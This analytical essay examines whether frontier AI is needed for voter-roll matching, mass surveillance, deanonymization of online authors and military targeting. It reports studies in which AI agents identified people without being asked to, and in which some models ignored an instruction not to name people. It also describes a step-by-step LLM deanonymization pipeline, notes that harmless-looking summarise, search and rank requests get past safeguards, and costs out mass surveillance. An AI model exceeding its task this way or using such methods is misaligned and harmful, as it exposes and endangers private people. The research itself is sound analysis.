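Most states refused to give the federal government complete voter rolls. Homeland Security obtained rolls from at least 47 states, but they appear to be public versions without Social Security or driving licence numbers. Reuters' *White House pushes for speedy review of voter rolls* describes an internal email saying that the department filled the gaps with data from Accurint, a commercial service. Some entries lacked even a year of birth, and a US official said that agents often received the names of citizens whose names were merely similar to immigrants'.

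In the earlier example, if the files gave the day and month of birth but not the year, the number of wrong links would rise from 20,000 to about 1.4 million. The example also assumes that everyone in one file is in the other, but few people in immigration files should be on a voter roll. If only 10,000 of the 10 million people appeared in both files, 20,000 pairs of strangers would still match on all three fields, and only about 30% of the links would be correct.

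KTNV's *Naming no names* reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) compared nearly 2.3 million Nevada voters with its own records and found 15,903 who "match an alien in DHS records". After checking by hand, in a process it described as rigorous, the department stood by 185 and was still reviewing 6,218. Nevada's own records indicated that all 185 were citizens. But Neugeboren (2026) explains in *185 noncitizen voters flagged by Trump admin in Nevada are likely citizens* that state officials can't be certain they looked up the right people, because the department had sent only voter numbers, without names or birth dates, and voters in different counties may share a number.

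The Justice Department's list of alleged noncitizen voters in California had more than one problem. The department told a judge that it had compared a partial voter file, bought from a company, with a list of people who have numbers in the immigration system, according to Mother Jones' *Trump’s list of alleged noncitizen voters in California* (2026). Citizens who immigrated can have such numbers too, so even a perfect match doesn't show that somebody is a noncitizen. Long Beach Post's *Over 40% of names on DOJ list of alleged noncitizens* reports that two data analysts at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that 8,880 of the 20,930 names were not in the state's current voter file. They also applied the government's method and estimated that it would wrongly flag nearly 7,500 naturalised citizens. Their project was suing the government, and the US attorney in Los Angeles, Bill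 Essayli, called the analysis "bogus". County officials also found numerous errors in their own quick checks.

Courts have interrupted the programme more than any technical difficulty. A federal judge blocked the expanded SAVE in June 2026 for breaking privacy laws, and the Supreme Court let it resume on 25 September while the case continues. *The Trump administration's voter roll crusade could continue* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that, the night before the November election, another judge ruled that the Justice Department and Homeland Security had no authority to send election officials lists of supposed noncitizens. The Justice Department dropped its lawsuit against California soon afterwards. The states that withheld Social Security numbers probably also hampered the search more than an AI company could have by withholding a model.

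### Where a better model could help

A frontier model is most likely to help when the information that identifies a person has to be worked out from prose. An interview note might mention "Danny, her sister's husband, who runs the garage by the bridge". To link Danny to a tax record, the software has to find the sister, her marriage and a business address in three other files, which is closer to investigating than to matching. For ordinary case notes, a cheap model can extract the names and dates and pass them to Splink. Recognising an anonymous author by writing style is a separate problem that belongs under surveillance.

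Checking matches is a larger job than finding them. Homeland Security asked its officers to vet five names an hour, but they rarely managed it. At five an hour, the 15,903 Nevada names would take about 3,200 hours, or a week's work for 80 officers. If the department found matches at the same rate among all 170 million registered voters, it would have nearly 1.2 million names to check, which would take 300 officers about 20 weeks. An AI agent that opened each person's files and drafted a finding could make this much faster. A frontier model might make fewer mistakes than an open-weight one, but either could meet a deadline that the officers could not, if the department let it search the files containing the answer.

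## Surveillance analytics

Record linkage works when files already contain names and dates, but most surveillance material lacks them. A camera films a stranger in a red hat, an intercepted message mentions "the usual place", and a forum post carries a made-up username. Software has to make this material searchable and, if possible, attach names to it.

Surveillance analytics includes recognising faces and number plates, describing what happens on video, reading messages in bulk, identifying anonymous authors and investigating one person across many sources. Frontier models add nothing to face and plate recognition, and are most likely to matter in long investigations.

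### Faces and number plates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public test of face recognition, in which a program searches for a photographed person in a gallery of known faces. The test measures two kinds of error. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that miss them, and the false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return a match. Operators set a threshold for how similar two faces must be before the program reports a match. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but more misses. Investigators can also skip the threshold and review the program's best candidates themselves.

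NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018), published before ChatGPT existed, tested programs mainly on 26.6 million fairly good portrait photos of 12.3 million people. The best programs missed the right person in fewer than 0.2% of searches, largely because of ageing, injuries and poor photos. Some of the errors NIST counted over the years came from faults in the test. When NIST (2021) removed pictures of tattoos, T-shirts and photographs hanging on walls, every program's miss rate fell.

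Vendors still report progress. In NIST's August 2026 results, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) ranked first in every mugshot test, including one with a gallery of 12 million people, and cut its errors on border photos by more than 40% in a year. Software from ROC (2025), an American company, searches 12 million faces in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware, fast enough for nearly 60,000 searches a day. Companies choose which results to advertise, but NIST ran the tests. There are also many suppliers. ID Tech Wire lists several newcomers to the NIST test alongside established firms such as NEC and SenseTime.

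Facial recognition software has little room left to improve at matching good portraits. Street footage is harder, and the number of faces makes even small error rates a problem. Suppose a city's cameras capture a million faces a day and the software checks each one against a watchlist, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Police would get about 1,000 false alerts a day, and if ten wanted people walked past, at most ten correct ones. Sharper cameras would help reduce the false alerts, but a language model wouldn't.

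Number plates are easier, because a plate is an ID number. Software reads the characters and stores them with the time and place, and a simple database query can list every car that passed an embassy four times in an hour. How much a police force can learn depends mostly on how many cameras feed the system. US police buy such tools from several companies. The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* lists Flock Safety, Motorola Solutions, Axon and Clearview AI among the main sellers of police AI. NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) reports that some experts worry less about plate readers than about real-time crime-centre software, which combines data from many sources for police.

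A frontier language model has no advantage at either task and may do worse, because the specialised program is faster, cheaper and more accurate.

### Searching video in plain language

Older video software could run only a few dozen searches preset by its makers, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Schneier's *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026). Newer tools accept searches in ordinary language. "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects," a European official told the newspaper. An intelligence officer can search for two men handing each other a bag, or a person who has changed clothes several times in a day.

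These tools combine a vision model with a language model, but the combination doesn't have to be large. In June 2026, the Japanese manufacturer i-PRO began selling cameras that use a built-in chip to watch for a typed description, such as "person lying down", according to Professional Security's *Fisheye cameras*. The cameras need no cloud service and can also process video from older cameras nearby. A company that sells access to a large cloud model couldn't stop such a system by withdrawing that access. The article repeats the manufacturer's description and gives no accuracy figures.

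Accuracy is the weak point of video analysis in general. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports that in a quarter of cases, models couldn't identify basic details such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun. Body cameras shake and sit close to the action, so footage from fixed street cameras may be easier to analyze. But a wrong description can also hide footage, because an officer who searches for "handcuffs" won't find a clip whose description omits them.

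No public test compares frontier and open-weight models on surveillance footage. The closest is probably Epoch AI's furniture test, on which open-weight models trailed frontier models by about seven months. An open-weight model is good enough for an agency that only wants to find red hats, but even frontier models may not be good enough to tell whether a man is holding a phone or a knife.

### What it would cost to watch every camera

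In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, estimated the cost of having AI process footage from every surveillance camera in the United States. He based this on 100 million cameras, one frame from each every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame, and a price of $0.10 per million tokens for a fairly good open-weight model.

The essay's arithmetic is correct. At one frame every 10 seconds, each camera produces 8,640 frames a day, or about 3.15 million a year. At 1,000 tokens per frame, that is 3.15 billion tokens, which cost $315 at $0.10 per million. For 100 million cameras the bill is $31.5 billion a year, which the essay rounds to $30 billion. If the price fell 13-fold a year, Roodman and Bye's average, the bill would be $2.4 billion after one year and about $190 million after two.

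The cost may not fall that fast for two years. If it fell 4.7-fold a year, the slower rate that Roodman and Bye found for older levels of performance, the bill after two years would still be about $1.4 billion, which the federal government could afford but is not trivial.

The other inputs matter as much as the price.

| Change to the estimate | Cost per year |
| --- | --- |
| None | $31.5 billion |
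| 70 million cameras | $22 billion |
| One frame every second | $315 billion |
| Only the 10% of frames where something moves | $3.2 billion |
| A 100-token description of each frame, at $0.40 per million tokens | $44 billion |

The figure of 70 million cameras is for 2018. It comes from a court brief that OpenAI and Google employees filed in support of Anthropic, quoted in *I want the deal that the US government got*. The number has probably grown since, so 100 million is plausible.

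Checking a frame every ten seconds is too infrequent for many purposes. For example, it has only a one in five chance of catching a two-second handover of a bag. But most cameras film empty car parks and corridors most of the time, and simple motion detection can skip those frames at almost no cost. An agency could use the savings to check frames ten times as often when something happens, for roughly the same total cost.

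Errors would cost more than the estimate allows for. The cameras would produce 864 billion frames a day, so a false alarm on one frame in a million would mean 864,000 false alarms a day. Checking each one for a minute would be full-time work for 1,800 people. A model that is wrong in one case out of four is far less reliable than that, although software can ignore an alarm unless the model raises it in several frames.

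Computing capacity is a bigger obstacle than money. The scheme needs 10 billion tokens a second, or 864 trillion a day. Agent Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), an automated news digest and so a weak source, put China's entire use at 140 trillion tokens a day in April 2026, about a sixth as much. If renting an AI chip costs $2 an hour, a seller who charges $0.10 per million tokens has to process 20 million tokens an hour on each chip to cover the rent. At that speed the scheme would need 1.8 million chips running continuously. If each draws about a kilowatt, they need nearly two gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors. An order of that size would also push the price up.

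Cameras that analyse their own footage avoid this problem, but the equipment costs money. *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, a Financial Times report (Olcott, 2026), describes a tender in Yaodu, China, that allowed $132,455 for 175 high-definition cameras with software that detects abnormal behaviour, or about $760 a camera. At that price, 100 million cameras would cost a one-time $76 billion before repairs, and American prices would probably be higher.

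Access to the footage is the hardest part. Sending one small picture every ten seconds takes little bandwidth, but the cameras belong to shops, households, car parks and transit systems, which keep their recordings on thousands of separate systems. The government would have to buy access, demand it or hack in. The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, protects some data that Americans share with third parties. The Supreme Court decided in 2018 that police generally need a warrant for a person's phone location history. Dwarkesh Patel's claim that Americans have no Fourth Amendment protection for shared data is therefore too broad, though it is closer to the truth when a shop owner willingly hands over a tape.

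The national total also makes the technology seem further off than it is. At the March 2026 price of $315 a camera per year, a police force with 1,000 cameras would pay $315,000 a year, about as much as a few officers cost. This calculation doesn't involve a frontier model. The essay predicts that open-weight models capable of mass surveillance will certainly exist by 2028, but cameras already on sale can nearly do one part of the job, taking notes on a camera feed.

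### Reading messages in bulk

Text is far cheaper to process than video. Suppose 300 million people each send 50 messages a day, averaging 30 tokens each. A model that reads each person's messages in one daily batch, with 500 tokens of instructions per batch, would process 600 billion tokens a day. At $0.10 per million tokens, that costs $60,000 a day, or $22 million a year. A model at $5 per million would cost about $1.1 billion a year. A large government could afford either, but the cheaper model would fit the budget of a mid-sized agency.

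Officials could search the result, for instance for everyone who mentioned a particular bridge. Software that compares texts by meaning would also find messages that describe the bridge without naming it. Officials could also have the model give each person a score, such as how likely they are to be planning an attack. Scoring is ordinary classification, so a small trained model may be enough unless the people under surveillance know about it and disguise what they write.

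The scores are less useful when the target is rarer. Suppose 3,000 of the 300 million people are planning violence. The cheap model finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. A better model finds 95% and wrongly flags 0.1%.

| | Cheap model | Better model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plotters flagged | 2,700 | 2,850 |
| Other people flagged | 3 million | 300,000 |
| People flagged for each plotter found | about 1,110 | about 106 |

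Neither list is fit to act on, but the better model saves a great deal of work. An agency without access to the better model could run the cheap model first, then have the best model it can get reread a month of messages for each of the 3 million people flagged. That would take 135 billion tokens, or $675,000 at $5 per million, because the second model would read messages for only 1% of the population.

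The same cheap model can be too crude to find terrorists but good enough to list a government's critics. If 30 million people criticise the government in their messages, the model would flag 27 million of them and 2.7 million other people, so about 91% of the names on the list would be right. A government that wants to intimidate its critics may accept that the other 9% are wrong.

In surveillance, too, the data is harder to get than the model. End-to-end encrypted messaging services keep no readable copy of messages, and in the United States police generally need a warrant for the contents of email. But public posts have no such protection, and police already hold jail calls, social media records and case files. The Spokesman-Review reports that they increasingly use AI to search these records.

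### Identifying anonymous authors

A government that reads a hostile post on a public forum still has to find out who wrote it. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tests how well language models can do this. ETH Zurich directed the work, and one co-author works at Anthropic.

Researchers tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify people from anonymised summaries of their online posts. To be able to check its answers, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their LinkedIn pages in their profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and usernames. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

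The agent identified 52% of users in one smaller Reddit set and 25% in another. The second set consisted of people discussing careers, whose posts often contained little beyond generic talk about software jobs. The researchers also ran the agent on real interviews with scientists that Anthropic had partly redacted and published. By the researchers' own judgement, it correctly identified 9 of 33 scientists and got two wrong.

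Web search makes it hard to tell how much the model contributes, so the researchers built a second system with four steps. A language model first extracts revealing details from each person's posts, such as a city, a profession or an unusual hobby. Software then turns each person's details into a list of numbers and finds the most similar profiles. Next, a cheap model (Grok 4.1 Fast) picks the most likely of the top 100, and a stronger one (GPT-5.2) checks that match. Finally, the system uses the model's stated confidence to decide whether to give a name or abstain.

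The test used 987 LinkedIn profiles, each of which had a match among about 89,000 Hacker News users. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are right. The table shows how many profiles the system matched correctly when it had to reach a given precision.

| Method | Matched at 90% precision | Matched at 99% precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older method, comparing listed attributes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
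| Similarity search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search plus GPT-5.2, low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search plus GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Lermen and colleagues didn't compare weak and strong models on this task, so their best evidence on model strength is the difference between low and high reasoning effort, which is how much the model works through a problem before answering. For an agency that accepts one wrong name in ten, high effort made no difference, but for one that accepts only one in a hundred, it identified about 90 more of the 987 people. On a harder task, matching Reddit users by the films they discussed, high effort raised the share matched at 90% precision from 5.2% to 8.5%. The amount people wrote mattered more. The system matched 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

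The share of people matched falls slowly as the number of candidates grows. At 90% precision, the system matched 68% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. Extending the trend gives about 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, though nobody has tested it at those sizes. The people in the test had chosen to publish their identities, and someone trying to hide would reveal less. The researchers expect the system to identify a smaller share of people in real life, but they don't expect its matches to be less accurate.

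In October, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) compared models more directly. Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, removed their names and asked 15 combinations of model and settings to identify them. Most combinations could run up to ten web searches. The five best identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people, and two of those five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. The best open-weight and closed models tested were therefore about one percentage point apart, but the test left out the strongest closed models of that month, such as GPT-6 Astra.

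Older models did much worse. Of 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42%, while Kimi K3 identified 97%. More reasoning also helped, raising the share of the full set that OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini identified from 25% to 39%.

The models' main difficulty was finding the right person through search. Once that person's name appeared in a search result, the models picked it out 91% of the time, but even the best model's searches returned the name for only 53% of the interviews. A government could improve on that by searching its own records, which a web search doesn't reach. Indexing employers and addresses better might well help more than using a more capable model.

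Recognising people by their writing style, rather than by the facts they mention, seems to need an even less capable model. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested software that only turns texts into numbers and compares them, using people's chatbot conversations. It linked at least one conversation to its author for 50% to 75% of people who used AI for coding, and for about 10% of people in a general collection. These figures allow the software to accept one wrong match in ten, which would produce many errors in a large population. The comparison also picks up what people write about, not just their style, and programmers tend to return to the same project.

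### Investigating one person

Finding a name is often the start of an investigation. Amodei feared that AI would then piece together the rest of the person's life, and *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lends this some support. In its experiments, AI agents combined weak clues with public evidence and sometimes identified people without being asked to. The researchers also repeated a well-known experiment that matched anonymous Netflix film ratings to real people. Where the data was thinnest, the agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for the older statistical method.

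The low price makes more people worth investigating. At $1 to $4 a person, identifying 10,000 people at a protest from their posts would cost $10,000 to $40,000, which would once have paid a detective for a few months. Identifying 300 million people this way would cost $300 million to $1.2 billion.

Governments also have material that researchers don't. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #13* describes a Chinese police database, left unsecured online, that combined face recognition with personal data to monitor foreigners. When databases like this already exist, much of the work of assembling information is linking records, and the model reads what doesn't fit into a database field.

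Frontier models probably have their largest advantage in long investigations, though the evidence is thin. Identifying the subject of an interview in ten searches is a short task with one right answer, whereas an investigator might follow someone through thousands of pages for weeks and have to notice that two alibis conflict. No public test measures that kind of work. In Epoch AI's trial of its own office tasks, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined work, which suggests that models that match frontier models on short tasks may not match them on long ones.

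### Chinese police and open-weight models

Chinese security services show how far a government can get without American models. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and China has many models of its own.

Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported in the autumn of 2025 that Chinese police were trying out DeepSeek's open-weight models to combine case data, write incident reports and advise officers at the scene. The military had asked for DeepSeek-based tools in dozens of procurement documents over six months. Chinese police journals also describe systems that use DeepSeek to analyse faces, vehicles and crowds on video. DeepSeek's leading text models don't accept images, so in many of these systems other software probably analyses the video and DeepSeek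 processes the text.

Most of the police uses were pilots. The Jamestown Foundation adds that officers mainly used DeepSeek to draft documents and that local police still relied heavily on manpower. It cites a 2024 book for this, which predates the DeepSeek boom, so practice may have changed. Articles in police journals also tend to describe what their authors hope for, so they are good evidence that the police want these systems but not that the systems work.

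The upgrade of China's cameras is further along. Olcott reviewed 12 local tenders with budgets of roughly 1 million to 10 million yuan per district, or about $150,000 to $1.5 million. With new equipment from Hikvision, China's largest maker of surveillance cameras, police can type "a woman wearing a red hat" to find matching footage. Because new cameras can cost up to three times as much, some forces keep their old ones and put small "AI PCs" between them and the data centre. Olcott doesn't name the models inside this equipment, so the report is evidence for small local models, but not for open-weight ones in particular.

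Data may be a greater advantage than any model. The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* reports that Chinese companies that work with the police get huge amounts of data to train their systems. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* reports that Anthropic has warned China could expand AI monitoring considerably by 2028.

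### How capable the AI has to be

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI giving his own opinion, argued in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that controlling a population doesn't take "a 'Nobel laureate' level of intelligence". Authoritarian governments have always needed a large, obedient bureaucracy. In East Germany, one person in a hundred informed for the secret police, on top of its full-time staff. The same share of Americans would be more than 3 million people, any of whom might leak, refuse or feel ashamed. AI agents could do the work without those risks.

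Barak's example is the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. Current models can do, or nearly do, much of its work. If AI agents replaced its staff, its leaders could order investigations of their political enemies in large numbers. Each agent would handle what looked like an ordinary audit, so even a well-behaved one might have no way to know that the target was chosen for political reasons, whereas a human auditor might notice from reading the news.

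Amodei of Anthropic and Barak agree that AI makes surveillance possible on a new scale, and Barak cites the Lermen study as an example. They disagree about how capable the AI has to be, with Amodei attributing the danger to powerful AI. How capable it has to be determines whether a company with a better model can prevent any of this surveillance by withholding it.

Most of the evidence on routine tasks supports Barak's view. Programs that predate chatbots can recognise faces, and cheap models can describe a street or pick out critics by the million. Chinese police are building their systems without the best American models. Errors are a much bigger problem for a government that wants to catch a few dangerous people than for one that wants its population to feel watched.

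The evidence on identifying people supports Anthropic more strongly. The older method matched almost nobody on LinkedIn and Hacker News, and similarity search alone matched few people at high precision. Strong language models did much better, and a model from April 2025 lagged far behind them. But Wen and Li found that by October 2026 open-weight models performed as well as the closed ones they tested. Anthropic was therefore right that this kind of surveillance needed powerful AI, but models that powerful were available to download within months of its refusal.

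Barak also thinks that a company's safeguards could work against mass surveillance even if they are imperfect, because a programme that has to cover everyone fails if the model often refuses. His argument is reasonable for an agency that depends on one company's model. Lermen and colleagues are more pessimistic, because their method uses requests to summarise, search and rank, each of which looks harmless by itself.

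Wen and Li tested a simple safeguard, an instruction not to identify people. On the 143 interviews, average accuracy in identifying people fell from 75% to 22%. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting stopped naming anyone, while Llama 4 Maverick named slightly more people than it had without the instruction. In 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already found it in its searches. An agency that runs an open-weight model can leave the instruction out.

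## Targeting support and autonomous weapons

Military targeting means choosing what to attack and with which weapon. Like surveillance, it is a chain of tasks.

| Step | What happens | Usual software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Find vehicles, launchers or buildings in drone and satellite images | Image-recognition models trained on labelled pictures |
| Fusion | Put images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map | Data-integration software with little AI |
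| Ranking | Score or order the possible targets | Small statistical models or fixed rules |
| Courses of action | Propose which aircraft or guns could strike, when and by what route | Planning programs and, more recently, language models |
| Drafting and checking | Write summaries and orders, and check them against the rules | Staff and lawyers, sometimes with language models |
| Guidance | Steer the weapon to the target | Satellite navigation or a small image-recognition model on board |

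In targeting support, language models mainly help with planning courses of action, drafting and checking. Neither of Anthropic's limits covered this work, as long as people decided whom to strike.

### Project Maven before chatbots

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones filmed far more than its analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by an executive at the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

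The first version of Maven used image recognition. People labelled objects in pictures by hand, and a model learned from these labels to draw a box around an object, such as a truck, and name it. By December 2017 they had labelled 150,000 images and expected to reach a million by January, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*.

Maven continued after Google, one of its first partners, withdrew in 2018 following employee protests. Palantir soon became the main industry partner, and the ceiling on its Maven contract rose above $1 billion in May 2025.

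Palantir's Maven Smart System shows the detections on a map with other intelligence. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. An officer can pick a detected target, compare the aircraft in range by distance, time and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. Staff used to move targets by hand between eight or nine systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Maven, said his analysts had spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that is roughly right, much of Maven's benefit comes from combining databases, which doesn't take a frontier model.

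The best-known measurement comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Soldiers find possible targets, check that they are lawful, rank them, assign them to firing units and, in the later stages, fire live rounds at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff and that many regard as the most efficient in US military history.

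The hundredfold difference in staff is hard to check. Probasco interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise, but the study doesn't report targets per hour or an error rate. It also compares an exercise, where there was no enemy fire, with a cell in Iraq that operated during a real war. The true reduction in staff could be much smaller than a hundredfold, though still very large.

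Claude had no part in that result. Palantir announced in November 2024, after Probasco's study came out, that it was bringing Claude to classified networks. CSIS reports that Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models there. The version Probasco describes relied on image recognition and software that passed requests up the chain of command.

The Pentagon depends on engineers to maintain its image-recognition models. When soldiers noticed that one algorithm got worse as the weather changed, the developers had to improve it. But at least 21 companies have worked on the system, and a contractor was responsible for adding and dropping them as needed, so any one of them could refuse to work on it without stopping the programme.

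Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. If a cell of 20 shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Faster detection leaves people less time to notice the software's mistakes.

### Lavender and lists of people

The evidence from Gaza suggests that ranking people as targets takes even less advanced AI than reading satellite images. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that, according to six Israeli intelligence officers they interviewed, the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to list tens of thousands of suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad for assassination.

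According to an account in Fortune (2024), Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, and its list held as many as 37,000 people at one point. Officers said the military knew the system was only 90% accurate, but that they spent only seconds on each name, mostly confirming that it belonged to a man. Fortune could not verify these claims.

Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred how Lavender probably works from a book and a presentation by Israeli officers. In February 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit first used in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a system built on the same technology.

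The technique is called positive-unlabelled learning. The software starts with people the military already considers militants, looks for features they have in common, and scores everyone else by how closely they match. The features might include sharing a chat group with a suspect or often changing phones. Officers set the threshold score, so they can lengthen the list of possible targets by lowering it. In a war, many civilians also change phones and addresses, and a militant's relatives and neighbours may share his contacts.

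The Israeli military (IDF) rejected the account in a reply to the Guardian. It described the system as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of people it may attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and said analysts must examine each target independently and assess the expected harm to civilians. The denial is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, but *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully test the reported claims without access to the systems.

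Neither account involves a frontier language model. The officers describe a scoring method from before the chatbot era that produced target lists in bulk, while the IDF describes record linkage, which free software can do.

The military was also willing to use a list reported to be "90% accurate". If that meant nine in ten people on the list were militants, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 people who weren't. Checking each name for an hour would have taken 100 analysts about nine weeks. According to the officers, the military chose speed instead. A government that accepts that level of accuracy has little need for a better model.

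### What language models added to Maven

Language models let an officer question Maven in plain language. According to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, one tool analyses uploaded files, another provides assistants that can draw on the military's own data, and a third lets staff without programming skills build new functions. A language model also helps staff find the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, which is normally slow. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, said that language models can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and suggest courses of action.

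An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced image-recognition models for Maven, estimated that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If the two gains multiply, a job that once took 50 hours takes five with image recognition and one with both. Losing the language model would bring it back to five hours, a serious delay in a battle but still far less than the 50 hours it took before Maven. The estimate comes from one person, and nobody has published the method behind it.

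In the 2026 war in Iran, the US military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. That doesn't settle how much Claude contributed, because the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are nearby and how long the military has had to prepare. The number also doesn't show how many of the targets were the right ones.

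Of the jobs language models do in Maven, finding patterns in months of detections is the most like a long investigation, so a frontier model is most likely to matter there. In the short run, though, Claude was hard for the Pentagon to replace mainly because no other company's model was ready on the classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in 2026 that connecting a model to those networks takes a lot of work and that the department had depended on one vendor.

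### Planning against the clock

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH, in which software companies had two weeks to build tools that help officers plan. The first took place in June. Officers made decisions about seven times faster with AI, and the Air Force reported no increase in mistakes.

The second asked for detailed plans to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Some of the AI's plans wouldn't have worked. Major General Robert Claude described the errors as subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. An officer is less likely to catch such a mistake than an absurd one.

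In the third experiment, in September 2025, six companies and one Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British officers on problems ranging from airstrikes to protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article, that AI tools proposed plans in less than a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were workable. The human teams took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were workable.

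The comparison favours the AI tools in several ways. The Air Force measured the best of several tools against typical human performance and did not publish the other tools' scores. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the organisers deliberately chose problems outside the officers' normal training and put the officers under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which the software retained but people forgot under pressure. The task was only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that forces can carry out. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said that none of the tools was ready for real operations.

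The best tool did well in large part because its developers had cleaned up the spreadsheets and put the written guidance into a form that their software could use. The experiments show that a good scaffold, built in two weeks, can produce useful drafts. They don't show whether the tool needed a frontier model, because the Air Force didn't name the companies or the models. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an initially sceptical participant, described some of the results as "about 80% solutions" that gave the team a starting point. Producing a starting point for people to work on is much easier than producing a plan that can be used unchecked.

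Checking AI proposals is likely to become the bottleneck. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that in one of the 2025 experiments, two companies' systems proposed more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour. Reading each for one minute would take more than 100 hours. The systems also ranked their proposals, so an officer might read only the top few, but then a ranking error matters as much as a planning error. The Air Force ran a larger experiment in May 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports early signs of faster decisions, but the analysis was still under way in July.

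### Which models plan best

Two tests from 2026 compare named models on military planning. The newer one, *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), covers mission analysis, in which a staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a plan. It gave 20 models ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve documents with gaps and contradictions. An AI judge checked the models' briefs against a list of 1,257 things that experts had said a good brief should contain or avoid. In one crisis, a brief had to recognise the tension between protecting Cuban civilians now and planning for regime change later.

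| Model | Items right | Listed mistakes per brief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (closed) | 61.8% | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 56.2% | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight, Chinese) | 55.6% | 3.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 53.4% | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight, Chinese) | 53.3% | 5.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (open-weight, American) | 48.9% | 3.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight, American) | 37.8% | 4.5 |

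The best open-weight model was level with Claude Opus 5 and about six points behind the leader. The test used only ten crises, so small differences between models could be chance. The Pentagon is unlikely to run a Chinese model for war planning, and the best American open-weight model was 13 points behind the leader. That gap matters only if every American company with a closed model refuses to supply the Pentagon.

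All the models were better at repeating facts than at drawing conclusions. They got 58% of the points that a single document stated outright and 33% of those they had to infer. Most failures were omissions, so a brief could read well and still lack something a commander needed. More reasoning effort didn't reliably help.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one. So nobody knows whether a typical staff would score higher or lower than 62%. The AI judge agreed with the majority of four military planners on 78% of the items they checked, and the planners often disagreed with each other.

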